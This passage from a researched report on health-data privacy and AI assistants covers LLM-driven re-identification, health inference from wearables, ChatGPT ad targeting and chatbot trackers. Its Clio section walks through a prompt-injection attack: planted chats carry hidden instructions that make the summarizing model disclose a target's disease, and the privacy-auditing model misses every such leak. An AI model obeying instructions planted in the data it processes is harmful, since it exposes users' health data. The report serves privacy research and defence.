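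How much the attacker already knows seems to matter more than how capable the software is. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) masked the personal details in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and had a language model fill them back in. With general material such as press-style summaries of the cases, the model recovered about 15 percent of the details. With access to the original judgments, it recovered 57 percent. Switching from an ordinary model to one that reasons at length before answering added about one percentage point with the general material and about nine with the original judgments.

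Outsiders who lack the original records can still search the web for matches, and language models have made this inexpensive. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from their data. An AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The success rate would be lower for people who try to hide their identities, which these users had not done.

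The team also tested a dataset much more like a company's chat logs. Anthropic had published interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists about their work, with some identifying details removed. Among the 33 who discussed their past research, the agent correctly identified an estimated nine and got two wrong. The nine is an estimate because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish under their own names, and Dana's blood sugar is probably not on the web. But if she has posted on a diabetes forum or raised money for a charity run, an agent has something to match with her records.

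A long history makes it easier to re-identify someone. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match two halves of each person's Reddit posts about films, they succeeded for 3 percent of the people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Few people write as much on a forum as a regular user writes to an assistant in a year.

### Publishing only the summaries

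A company can publish general statements about what its users discuss without releasing their conversations. Anthropic does this with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. One language model writes a short description of each chat, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. A larger model summarizes each remaining group, and another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. Clio removes summaries that score 2 or less.

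In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built. They invented 100 medical conversations and hid each in turn among 1,000 real chats from a public collection. Their attacker knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, and tries to find out which disease the target has.

The attack exploits Clio's rule of discarding groups with fewer than 50 chats. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention the target's age, sex and symptom, each with hidden instructions for the models that will process it. If Clio puts the target's chat in the same group, it keeps the group, and the instructions direct the summarizing model to state the target's disease. Otherwise, Clio discards the group.

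The results depended heavily on which models ran the copy. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker could name a disease with confidence for 65 percent of the targets and was almost always right. With Anthropic's Claude models, the attacker could do so for only 17 percent, but was always right. Someone guessing from the age, sex and symptom alone was right about 22 percent of the time. The attack weakened as the number of chats grew, and Anthropic would normally run Clio on millions. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attack worked on only 2 percent of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

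Across all the models, 163 summaries revealed a target's disease, and the model auditing them for privacy flagged none. It gave more than half of them the top score because they contained no names or places. The audit had the same weakness as Safe Harbor, because it checked for names when age, sex and symptom together were enough to identify the target.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It told the researchers it was considering better filters and tighter access. In an August 2026 pilot, it opened the system to some outside researchers and published the resulting summaries. Outside testers hired for the pilot could not re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the tests did not cover planted conversations, and that outside researchers who know a study's design would be well placed to plant them.

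Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, where the attacker would have to get dozens of fake chats and the target's chat into the same sample. The risk to Dana from a published summary is therefore small. But the models that were supposed to remove her details often left them in, so her protection comes mainly from the number of other users and the difficulty of planting chats.

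Annamalai and colleagues say Microsoft summarizes health conversations in much the same way as Clio, but they have not attacked Microsoft's system. OpenAI's system leaves less room for hidden instructions because it sorts chats into fixed categories and publishes only totals across at least 100 users. In the Clio tests, a rival design used differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise. This design made the attacker's answers much less reliable, but its summaries covered fewer of the topics people had discussed.

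## What can be learned from wearable data alone?

Data from a watch is a long series of numbers, such as steps per hour, heart rate and minutes asleep, with no free text where a name or clinic could be missed in editing. Although it looks more harmless than a doctor's notes, someone who obtains it could identify the wearer by matching the nameless readings to other readings from the same person. They could also infer a condition, such as diabetes, from the readings themselves.

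To recognize Dana, an attacker needs a second sample of her data with her name on it. Her diabetes can be inferred from her readings alone, using a model trained on other people whose diagnoses are on file. Recognition matters when the company behind her assistant passes her readings to someone else without her name, but inference matters even if the readings never leave the company.

### Recognizing someone by their movement

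Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, tested whether an employer could use step data to put names to patient records. In their hypothetical case, a health care network shares nameless records that include step data from a weight-loss program, and the employer has named step data from its own wellness program. The team used a US national survey in which 14,451 people had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week. They added up each person's movement in 20-minute blocks, trained software on the data from Monday through Wednesday, and had it identify people from their Thursday and Friday data. It matched about 95 percent of the adults.

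Most of that success came from demographics. The software also had each person's age, sex, education, income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. Among 4,720 adults in one round of the survey, it matched 81 percent using those six facts alone, 6 percent using movement alone, and 32 percent using movement, age and sex. Movement was therefore mainly useful for choosing among the few people with the same demographics, and a pool of millions would have many more people sharing each set of demographics. Coarser data gave only modest protection, since the software still matched 87 percent when it had one movement total per day instead of one every 20 minutes and also had all six facts.

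Finer readings make it easier to identify people by their movement. In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) used wrist sensors that took 80 readings a second and three minutes of walking from each person. When the training and test data included seconds from the same days, their best model picked the right person out of 13,367 in 41 percent of cases. When the test data came from a later day, the best result was 5 percent out of 10,770 people, more than 500 times better than guessing. In groups of 100 people, the later-day figure was 28 percent, and it rose to 59 percent with 30 minutes of walking.

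Much of the earlier research looks more alarming because it tested small groups. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, reviewed 72 studies and found that software typically identified 86 to 100 percent of people correctly, sometimes from a few seconds of data. In one study, 50 seconds of toothbrushing was enough to tell 51 people apart with 96 percent accuracy. Only four of the 72 studies had more than 100 participants, and the largest had 421. Chikwetu and colleagues also point out that matching two unnamed samples doesn't identify anyone until one of them is linked to a name. Hallaj and colleagues call this kind of matching "pseudo-reidentification" and report that it has worked with up to 86 percent accuracy on data from continuous glucose monitors, which many people with diabetes wear.

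Newer models may be better at picking one person out of a large crowd. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) describes Sensori, a model that condenses a day of raw wrist movement into 768 numbers. For people who were not in the training data, two days from the same person typically scored 0.94 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while days from two different people typically scored 0.61. Part of this gap comes from the training, which rewarded the model for making one person's days look alike. The team did not test whether Sensori could pick someone out of a crowd, which depends more on the most similar stranger than on the typical one.

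### Recognizing someone by their heartbeat

Some watches can take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signal. That signal depends partly on anatomy, so it might be harder to disguise than a walk. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) combines public collections covering 109 people. It considers an attacker who has named ECGs from some of them and tries to find the same people in a collection without names. The attacker must also recognize when an ECG belongs to someone outside the named group, a step that many earlier studies left out.

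The attack was right 85 percent of the time. At the best cutoff, it wrongly matched 15.6 percent of the strangers to someone the attacker knew and mistook 12.8 percent of the known people for strangers. Accuracy was similar, at 86 percent, for an attacker with full access to the target collection, a scenario the team considers unrealistic. It was 74 percent for an attacker who does not know who is in the collection. In every case, the attacker's samples came from the same collections as the targets, and so from the same equipment. Matching a watch ECG to a hospital ECG would probably be harder.

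In a large file, the error rate for strangers could make most matches wrong. Suppose an attacker has named ECGs from 100 people and searches a file of 10,000 people that includes all of them. At the reported rates, the attack would correctly match about 87 of the 100, but it would also produce about 1,540 false matches among the other 9,900, so only about one match in 19 would be right.

A stranger would therefore find it hard to recognize Dana from her watch data, and the biggest obstacle is getting a sample with her name on it. Companies that already serve her have one. If Dana connected the same watch to a fitness app and to her assistant, both companies would hold identical numbers for the same days. The fitness company could then find her in a nameless copy of the assistant's data without any of these models. It could search for a week of her step counts, much as an insurer could have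 searched the Australian billing file for a patient's yearly total.

### Working out whose data trained a model

A company might share a model trained on heart signals instead of the signals themselves. An attacker could then try to work out whether a given person's data was used to train the model, which is called membership inference. This can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the training group had the same disease.

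Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), largely the same group as in the ECG linkage study, trained four kinds of model on each of five public ECG collections for *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*. Their strongest attacker has ECGs from the target, can obtain the lists of numbers the model converts them into, and already knows some people in the training data. The attacker checks whether the target's numbers lie close to those people's numbers.

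For two of the collections, this attack identified every member in the test when the model had learned by comparing altered copies of the same heartbeat. One of those collections consists entirely of patients with congestive heart failure, so identifying a member reveals the diagnosis. On the largest collection, which covers patients with high blood pressure, the attack found at most 28 percent of members when tuned to falsely flag 1 percent of non-members. Models that had learned by filling in missing stretches of the signal revealed less through these numbers.

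The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each of the two collections covers only about 15 people, whom the team had to divide among training, tuning and testing the attack. The non-members came from other collections, recorded on different equipment, so the attack may have detected the equipment rather than the person, as the paper acknowledges. The risk seems greatest for a model trained on a small group of patients from one clinic, and smaller for one trained on millions of watch users.

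### Inferring a condition

Apple, Google and university researchers have built what they call foundation models for wearable data. Each model first learns general patterns from a huge number of readings without diagnoses attached. It then needs data from a much smaller group of people with known conditions to learn each prediction.

Apple's model is the most relevant to AI assistants because it uses the kind of data that people share with them. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from about 162,000 volunteers, consisting of hourly values for 27 ordinary iPhone and Apple Watch measures such as steps, resting heart rate, walking speed and overnight wrist temperature. They tested it on 57 health predictions, including past diagnoses, smoking history and medication.

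Researchers usually score such predictions by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Apple's model scored about 0.8 for heart failure and about 0.7 for taking calcium channel blockers, a common type of blood pressure drug. A week of watch data therefore gives some indication of what medication a person takes, though not a reliable one.

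Google trained its SensorFM model on far more data, more than a trillion minutes of readings from five million people (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*). In tests on 13,985 participants from three studies, it beat a conventional model built from hand-designed measures on 34 of 35 predictions, which included heart, metabolic and mental health.

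SensorFM did less well against demographics alone, beating them on 24 of the 30 predictions where the team compared the two. Demographics were enough to predict some outcomes well, including insulin resistance, which often comes before type 2 diabetes. So the watch may not add much to what a company could guess about Dana's condition from her age and other basic facts.

Google's team also connected SensorFM's predictions to a health assistant. The Gemini model wrote health summaries for 31 real people, and four clinicians rated them. The clinicians did not rate summaries based on the predictions significantly worse than those based on actual measurements. An assistant could therefore use a guess about Dana's health in much the same way as a lab result, even if she had never connected her clinic.

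Raw movement data is more informative about some conditions than others. Sensori's developers had recordings from 122,640 people in the UK, China and the US, and trained it on about 91,000 of them and tested it on the other 31,600 or so. It could tell men from women almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996 among the British test participants. Adding its output to what a doctor might already know, such as age, weight and smoking, improved the detection of 52 of 102 conditions. The biggest gains were for multiple sclerosis, essential tremor and Parkinson's disease, followed by schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Detection improved for only three of the ten hormonal and metabolic conditions, which again suggests that Dana's diabetes would be hard to infer from her movements.

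Sensori also improved predictions of who would receive a diagnosis within six years for 26 of 87 conditions, including depression and alcohol problems. The team notes that some of these people may already have been ill but undiagnosed when they wore the sensor. That possibility is more troubling for privacy than the prediction of future illness, because the watch would hold evidence of a disease before there was any medical record to protect.

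Sensori uses raw movement data at ten readings a second, which an assistant would not normally receive. Coarser data reveals much less. When the researchers used only the average and spread of each person's movement, the AUROC for predicting sex fell to between 0.54 and 0.64. But Apple's results show that hourly summaries of several measures still carry useful information about health.

The pulse signal that a watch records by shining light through the skin can also reveal health information. Apple's *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) showed that a model trained on this signal could predict self-reported conditions better than demographics and heart rate could. According to *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026), Apple later used pulse data from 213,593 people to estimate age with an average error of 2.43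 years. Freely available models were off by 8 to 10 years, but their data came from only 906 people, all surgical patients under anesthesia. The comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that the companies that sell the watches can infer more than outsiders can.

*Wrist Photoplethysmography Predicts Dietary Information* (2025) found signs of recent meals and how full people felt in pulse signals from Apple Watch users. That information about Dana would be useful to a restaurant, and most people would not think of it as medical. SleepFM, a Stanford University model, predicts disease from overnight recordings from sleep clinics, but those recordings include brain waves and other signals that an ordinary watch does not collect.

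### A poor diagnosis can still be a good advertising target

Most of these predictions are too inaccurate for a doctor to rely on, but advertisers need much less accuracy, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 2 percent of people have a condition, and a detector flags 80 percent of the people who have it (80 percent sensitivity) and 10 percent of those who don't (90 percent specificity).

Out of 10,000 people, 200 have the condition, and the detector flags 160 of them. It also flags 10 percent of the other 9,800, which is 980 people. In total it flags 1,140 people, of whom 160 have the condition, or about 14 percent. In general, with p for the share of people who have the condition,

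share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Of the 1,140 people the detector flagged, 160 have the condition, so a doctor who treated them all would be wrong six times out of seven. But an advertiser who showed an ad to 1,140 people at random would reach only about 23 people with the condition. Using the detector's list would reach seven times as many, and each wrong guess would waste only an ad.

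The detector's flags are less often right when the condition is rarer, but the concentration of patients in the flagged group changes much less. If one person in 1,000 has the condition, fewer than 1 percent of the flags are right, but the flagged group contains nearly eight times as many patients as a random group of the same size. If 10 percent of people have it, 47 percent of the flags are right, and the flagged group contains a little under five times as many patients as a random group.

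The detector in this example is better than most of the wearable models. Its accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the condition. The table covers weaker detectors under the same assumption. Each one flags 10 percent of people without the condition. In every case, 2 percent of people have the condition.

| AUROC | People with the condition that it flags | Flags that are right | Concentration |
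|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 (the example) | 80% | 14% | 7.0 times |
| 0.8 (about Apple's score for heart failure) | 46% | 9% | 4.3 times |
| 0.7 (about Apple's score for calcium channel blockers) | 29% | 6% | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 (guessing) | 10% | 2% | 1 time |

Even the detector with an AUROC of 0.7, which would be useless in a clinic, nearly triples the share of likely customers among the people an advertiser targets. Part of that gain comes from age, which watch data reveals and which strongly affects heart disease risk. An advertiser who already targets by age would therefore gain less than the table suggests.

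Accuracy can be much higher when a detector looks for something specific and flags very few people. According to *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, 84 percent of the alerts in the Apple Heart Study, which looked for irregular heartbeats, were correct. Screening low-risk people still produces many false alarms, according to the same review. People who are wrongly flagged also have a privacy interest. In the worked example, 980 healthy people end up on a list of likely patients, and an insurer or employer who obtained it might treat them as patients.

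### A ring-fence around medical records only

If a ring-fence covered Dana's lab results and prescriptions but not her steps, sleep and heart rate, the company could not look up her diagnosis but could still estimate it. For her diabetes the estimate would be rough, and her age might reveal nearly as much. Someone with Parkinson's disease or bipolar disorder would lose more privacy, because raw movement data gives much stronger evidence of those conditions.

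OpenAI's current promise does not have this gap, because it covers synced data, including phone and watch readings, though not conversations about them. Meta's topic-based rule for ads is less certain to help, since a conversation about Dana's daily walks could seem to be more about a hobby than about health.

Combining medical records with watch data creates another risk. If enough users connect both, the company has the data it needs to learn what diabetes looks like in watch data. It could then apply that detector to people who connected only a watch. OpenAI's wording would rule out using such a detector on synced data to target ads, but it doesn't clearly rule out building one, because the promise on training covers only its foundation models.

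Asking users for consent does not fully solve this problem either. Google trained an earlier wearable model, described in *LSM-2* (2025), on data from people who had agreed to research use of their steps, heart rate and sleep. Google told them that the data would not include their names or email addresses. This protects them from easy identification, but Google or anyone else with the model can use it to make predictions about people who never took part.

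A company could avoid much of this by promising not to use any data to infer health conditions for advertising. Anthropic's broad definition of consumer health data comes closest to such a promise, but taken literally it covers far more than watch data, including what Dana buys and asks about.

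## Can health data reach advertising without any record being shared?

An advertiser can profit from Dana's diabetes without anyone sharing her record, looking up her diagnosis or breaking a published promise. An ad system only has to predict which ad she will respond to, and her diabetes affects what she asks, what the assistant answers and what she buys.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's published instructions for advertisers explain a fair amount about how ChatGPT picks the ads below its replies. The system first checks whether the user is eligible for ads, which means being an adult with a Free or Go account in a country where ads run. It then checks whether the conversation is suitable for advertising.

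Next it estimates how relevant each available ad is. According to OpenAI, it considers the subject and intent of the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of the conversations where they want their ads to appear. If ad personalization is on, it also considers signals from the rest of the person's use of ChatGPT.

The ads then compete in what OpenAI calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI has not published the formula. In the usual version, an ad's score is the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up:

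price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's chance of a click) / winner's chance of a click.

Suppose a pizza chain bids $5 per click and a company selling low-carbohydrate meal kits bids $3. For an average person asking about dinner, the system gives each ad a 1 percent chance of a click. That figure is realistic. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a click rate of 1.3 percent for ads run in ChatGPT by Deda's employer, the marketing software company SE Ranking. The pizza ad wins with a score of 5 cents to the meal kit's 3 cents. If the system predicts that Dana is twice as likely as average to click on the meal kit, its score rises to 6 cents. The meal kit ad then wins, and the company pays $2.50 per click. The company never asked to reach people with diabetes, and the calculation doesn't include the word.

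### From a lab result to a meal-kit ad

Dana is a hypothetical user. The published rules would allow OpenAI's system to make the series of choices below, but nobody outside the company knows whether it ever has.

Her A1c result and metformin prescription are in her synced record. OpenAI promises not to target ads with synced data, so the ad system should never read them, and the separation works at this step.

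ChatGPT reads the record when she asks for restaurants, and it leaves out the pasta bar. OpenAI's July promise would have kept that whole conversation out of ad targeting, but the November wording does not mention it. The placement rules wouldn't block an ad either, because the conversation is about restaurants and carbohydrates come up only in passing.

During the conversation, Dana says she is trying to eat fewer carbohydrates, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory. OpenAI does not create memories directly from synced records, but this one came from what she said. She could have prevented it by turning memory off or using a temporary chat.

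Three weeks later she asks for quick weeknight dinners. If she has left ad personalization and its "Past chats and memory" option on, the system can take the note into account when choosing ads. A filter for sensitive conversations would detect nothing sensitive, because the question is about cooking and the note is about food.

OpenAI's product rules would allow the meal-kit ad if it made no medical claims, but a blood glucose tracking app would probably need individual approval.

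With a normal A1c, Dana would probably have gotten different restaurants and made no remark about carbohydrates. Her health data therefore influenced the ad, and after the first step only her own settings could have prevented this. She can check part of the process because OpenAI lets users see the topics it uses to make their ads relevant. She can also delete those topics, but this does not affect her chats, so the system could presumably infer the same topics again.

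### Filters for sensitive conversations

When OpenAI announced in January that ads were coming, it proposed to keep them away from sensitive topics such as health. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) objected that the company had not explained what counted as "sensitive" or how broadly it would define "health". It warned that someone asking how to unwind after a stressful day might see an ad for alcohol delivery. OpenAI has since banned alcohol ads and published examples of sensitive conversations, which answers part of the objection.

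The examples in OpenAI's current policy are narrower than its original wording. In February, OpenAI wrote that ads could not appear near topics "like health, mental health or politics". The current policy covers a sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and serious mental distress in a particular person. Search Engine Journal noticed that OpenAI updated the February post as recently as August 11 but left the broader wording in place. Someone who read only that post would expect no ads beside any health question.

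On July 23 SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States and got ads on 26 percent of them overall and 29 percent of those about healthcare. AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, had shown ads on only 2.6 percent of the same healthcare prompts. Most of the healthcare ads in ChatGPT were relevant. Deda classed 5 percent as off-topic, compared with 14 percent of all ads. SE Ranking sells software for tracking such ads, and Search Engine Journal pointed out that its healthcare prompts were shopping questions rather than personal health conversations. The figures are therefore not evidence that OpenAI broke its rule, but they suggest that the rule leaves a lot of health-related conversation open to advertising.

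Software has to apply the rule to every conversation, and it will make mistakes. OpenAI has not published an error rate. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes such mistakes in a system for placing ads in chatbots. Its developers collected 30,000 conversations labeled by people and used most of them to train a model to decide when an ad would be useful. Words related to products could trigger an ad even when the user wasn't shopping, and this bias was hard to train away. A filter for sensitive subjects can make the opposite mistake and miss a serious subject described in ordinary words. For example, a question about comfortable shoes for numb feet names no disease, but numbness in the feet is a common sign of nerve damage from diabetes.

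Even a very accurate filter would miss many conversations at ChatGPT's scale. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health data in 21 percent of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. If that share held everywhere, about 210 million of every billion conversations would contain personal health data. A filter that missed 1 percent of those, a rate chosen only for illustration, would miss about 2.1 million.

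The share of missed conversations that would carry an ad depends on their topic. SE Ranking's 26 percent applies to shopping questions. For a broader mix, Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that academic researchers collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 simulated conversations, or about 3 percent. At these rates, roughly 60,000 to 550,000 of the missed conversations would carry an ad. Not all of them would involve a condition that OpenAI considers sensitive, so the number of actual violations would be lower.

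One person's risk grows with each health conversation. If Dana has 50 a year, the chance that the same filter misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. A stricter filter would miss fewer, but it would also block ads in more harmless conversations, which would cost OpenAI money.

### Signals that stand in for a diagnosis

Even a perfect filter would let an ad appear beside Dana's question about weeknight dinners. Her taste for low-carbohydrate food acts as a proxy for her diabetes. A proxy is an innocuous-looking signal that carries nearly the same information as a sensitive one. Low-carbohydrate cooking is a poor proxy on its own, because many people eat that way to lose weight, but several poor proxies together can make a good one.

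Suppose 10 percent of users have diabetes, so the odds that a random user has it are 1 to 9. If people with diabetes are five times as likely as others to ask about low-carbohydrate food, the odds for someone who asks are 5 to 9, a 36 percent chance. If they are also three times as likely to ask about walking after meals, the odds for someone who asks about both are 15 to 9, a 63 percent chance. These ratios are made up, and the second clue would add less in practice because real habits overlap. But an ad system can combine many more clues, and it can do so without labeling the result "diabetes".

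The main weakness of Meta's rule against using health chats to choose ads is that, even if it caught every question about metformin, Meta's system could use Dana's recipes and evening walks to assemble much the same group of people. Critics call this a proxy audience. EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) announced a letter from 36 advocacy groups to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. The groups complained that chatbot conversations often include health disclosures and that Meta had not asked users to opt in. Meta's exclusion of health topics partly addresses these complaints. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information. The risks participants raised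 included profiling and advertising.

In January 2022, Meta removed options that let advertisers target people by their interest in health causes, such as "World Diabetes Day", along with options that referred to religion, politics and sexual orientation. Advertisers could still choose related interests, and the change did not affect how Meta's system chose which eligible people saw an ad.

European auditors can also miss health information that a platform infers. EU law bans online platforms from using sensitive data, including health data, to profile people for ad targeting. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers having no option to select sensitive categories. Auditors are also supposed to verify that a platform's AI does not infer those categories from combinations of ordinary data, which they cannot do by checking the options advertisers see.

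### Ad systems that learn from clicks

An advertiser who targets nobody in particular still gets a selected audience, because the platform decides who sees the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization* by buying job ads with identical targeting and measuring who saw them. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. They also ran ads with pictures so transparent that software could see them but people could not. The audiences were still skewed, so Facebook's own analysis of the pictures was affecting delivery before viewers could react to them.

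Clicks then increase the skew. Suppose the maker of a glucose app buys ads for all US adults, and the first 10,000 views include 1,000 by people who have asked about low-carbohydrate food. Forty of those 1,000 views lead to clicks, as do 60 of the other 9,000. The system now predicts a click rate of 4 percent for the low-carbohydrate group and 0.7 percent for everyone else. At the same bid, the ad scores six times as high in the auction for someone like Dana, so she sees it much more often, even though neither the app's maker nor anyone at the ad company chose to target people with diabetes.

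ChatGPT has the parts needed for health data to reach advertising without any record being shared. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that an advertiser can ask ChatGPT to deliver an ad to people likely to buy or sign up. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads are getting conversion optimization*, the system learns who these people are from data on past purchases and adjusts delivery to reach them.

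Those purchases happen on advertisers' websites, which can report them to OpenAI through a piece of code called a pixel. Under OpenAI's *Conversion measurement*, the pixel can include customer details in hashed form, converted into a fixed code. The same email address always produces the same code, so companies can match customers without exchanging the addresses. If Dana buys test strips from a shop that uses the pixel, OpenAI could learn of the purchase and connect it to her account without involving a clinic or synced record.

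Advertisers can also upload lists of their own customers. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, they can restrict a campaign to the people on a list, exclude those people, or multiply their bids for them by 0.1 to 10. A list must match at least 25,000 ChatGPT users before an advertiser can use it to restrict a campaign or change bids. A large seller of glucose monitors could easily have enough customers, nearly all of whom would have diabetes or a close interest in it. OpenAI's promise about synced data doesn't apply to these lists, so whether the seller could use this one depends on OpenAI's separate data-use requirements for them.

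Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, whose totals gave the 3 percent figure above, audited ChatGPT's ads using 91 accounts that simulated users from neighborhoods with different incomes and racial makeups. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2 percent for every additional $1,000 of household income. At that rate, an account with $50,000 more income has about a third of the odds of seeing an ad (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The team could not tell whether this came from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences in the simulated conversations. They found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

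Language models can add their own bias when they judge whether an ad is relevant. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same ads ten times for queries that differed only in a demographic phrase. Ads for engineering jobs got one "good" and nine "fair" ratings when the query referred to a man, and three "fair" and seven "bad" when it referred to a woman. The paper presents this as one of the larger differences, so it is not typical. Whether the phrase "I have diabetes" would shift the ratings in the same way is untested.

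### Trackers on chatbot websites

Conversations can also reach advertising companies through the chatbot's web page. Most commercial sites load code from other companies to measure visits and ad performance. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded the traffic Chrome sent. They searched that traffic for the prompt, the conversation's title and web address, and the account holder's name and email, including encoded versions.

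In a normal session, 17 of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier with advertising, analytics or social media companies. Recipients can use an identifier to link other data to the conversation, even though the identifier doesn't contain the text. If the address is public, they could also open the conversation. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, which reconstructs what visitors see on a page.

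Jazlan and colleagues found that Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. This is good evidence that Duck.ai keeps conversations out of advertising, because its maker removes users' internet addresses before passing on their questions. It is weaker evidence for Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta run their own advertising businesses. Gemini sent page titles containing words from the prompt to Google Analytics, which the researchers did not count as a third party because Google owns it. Among the seven chatbots with a private mode, they found no sharing of conversation content or identity with third parties when that mode was on.

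The single prompt was a limitation because some leaks happen only when a user keeps using the chatbot. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including seven meant for health or emotional support. They asked each chatbot two questions in separate conversations, then switched between the conversations. Half of the 42 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words.

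The titles leak because a chatbot typically summarizes each conversation in a few words and uses the summary as the page title, which tracking code reads automatically. The title can therefore reveal what the user discussed, whereas the title of a shop's page for running shoes is harmless. When Bekos and colleagues looked closely at nine of the leaking chatbots, all nine sent titles when the user returned to an earlier conversation, while only six leaked anything as soon as the user submitted a question.

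ChatGPT was one of the 21 that leaked conversation titles. Its pages sent the titles to Meta and the user's email address, possibly in hashed form, to Google. Bekos and colleagues confirmed that OpenAI removed the trackers before the team published, and the test accounts had no health records connected. The finding still matters for a ring-fence because a title is derived data. If ChatGPT had named one of Dana's conversations "A1c of 7.1 explained", a promise covering only synced data would not have kept that title from Meta.

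The health chatbots leaked less than the legal and educational ones. About 3 percent of the health chatbots' requests to trackers contained a title, a prompt or an email address. But the leaks included the exact words of a message about feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping.

Both teams studied websites rather than phone apps. Bekos and colleagues worked from the eastern United States and accepted every request for consent to tracking, so users who refuse, or who live in Europe, might be tracked less. Browser traffic doesn't include data a company sends from its own servers, so the true amount of sharing could be higher. Neither team could see what the recipients did with the data, including whether any of it changed an ad.

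### What the advertiser learns

Dana's diabetes can change which ads she sees even if the meal-kit company never finds out about it. The usual reply to such concerns, that advertisers see only aggregate results, addresses only what the company can learn about her. The same is true of OpenAI's practice of not showing an advertiser which people on an uploaded list it matched.

Dana's protection is also weaker once she clicks an ad. OpenAI lets advertisers put tracking codes in their ads' links. A company could run one group of ads with the context hint "managing blood sugar" and another with "quick family dinners", and give each group's links a different code. If OpenAI accepted those hints, the company could learn from the code on Dana's visit which description she had matched. If she ordered, it would also have her name and address. The match might be loose, because context hints are only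 guidance for the system, but the company would still have a clue to her health that it could not get from OpenAI's reports.

### The missing audit

No published study appears to have tested whether ads from OpenAI or Meta change after someone tells an assistant about a health condition. The ChatGPT audit varied income and race, and the tracking studies examined what data left the browser, not which ads people then saw.

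The test would be fairly simple to design for ChatGPT. Researchers would create pairs of matching accounts, have one account in each pair discuss a diabetes diagnosis, and later ask both the same ordinary shopping questions. They would repeat this with ad personalization off, which should remove any difference from past chats and memory. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent in the share of ads for diet or glucose products, they would need about 430 ads in each group. This would take roughly 1,700 prompts per group at SE Ranking's rate of 26 ads per 100 commercial prompts.

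Researchers would do better to ask about subjects where no single advertiser dominates. In SE Ranking's sample, Hungryroot accounted for 80 percent of the food and drink ads. Both accounts would therefore see mostly Hungryroot ads when they asked about dinner, and Dana could not infer from seeing one how ChatGPT had used her health data. Travel questions would have a similar problem, since Booking.com accounted for 63 percent of the ads there.

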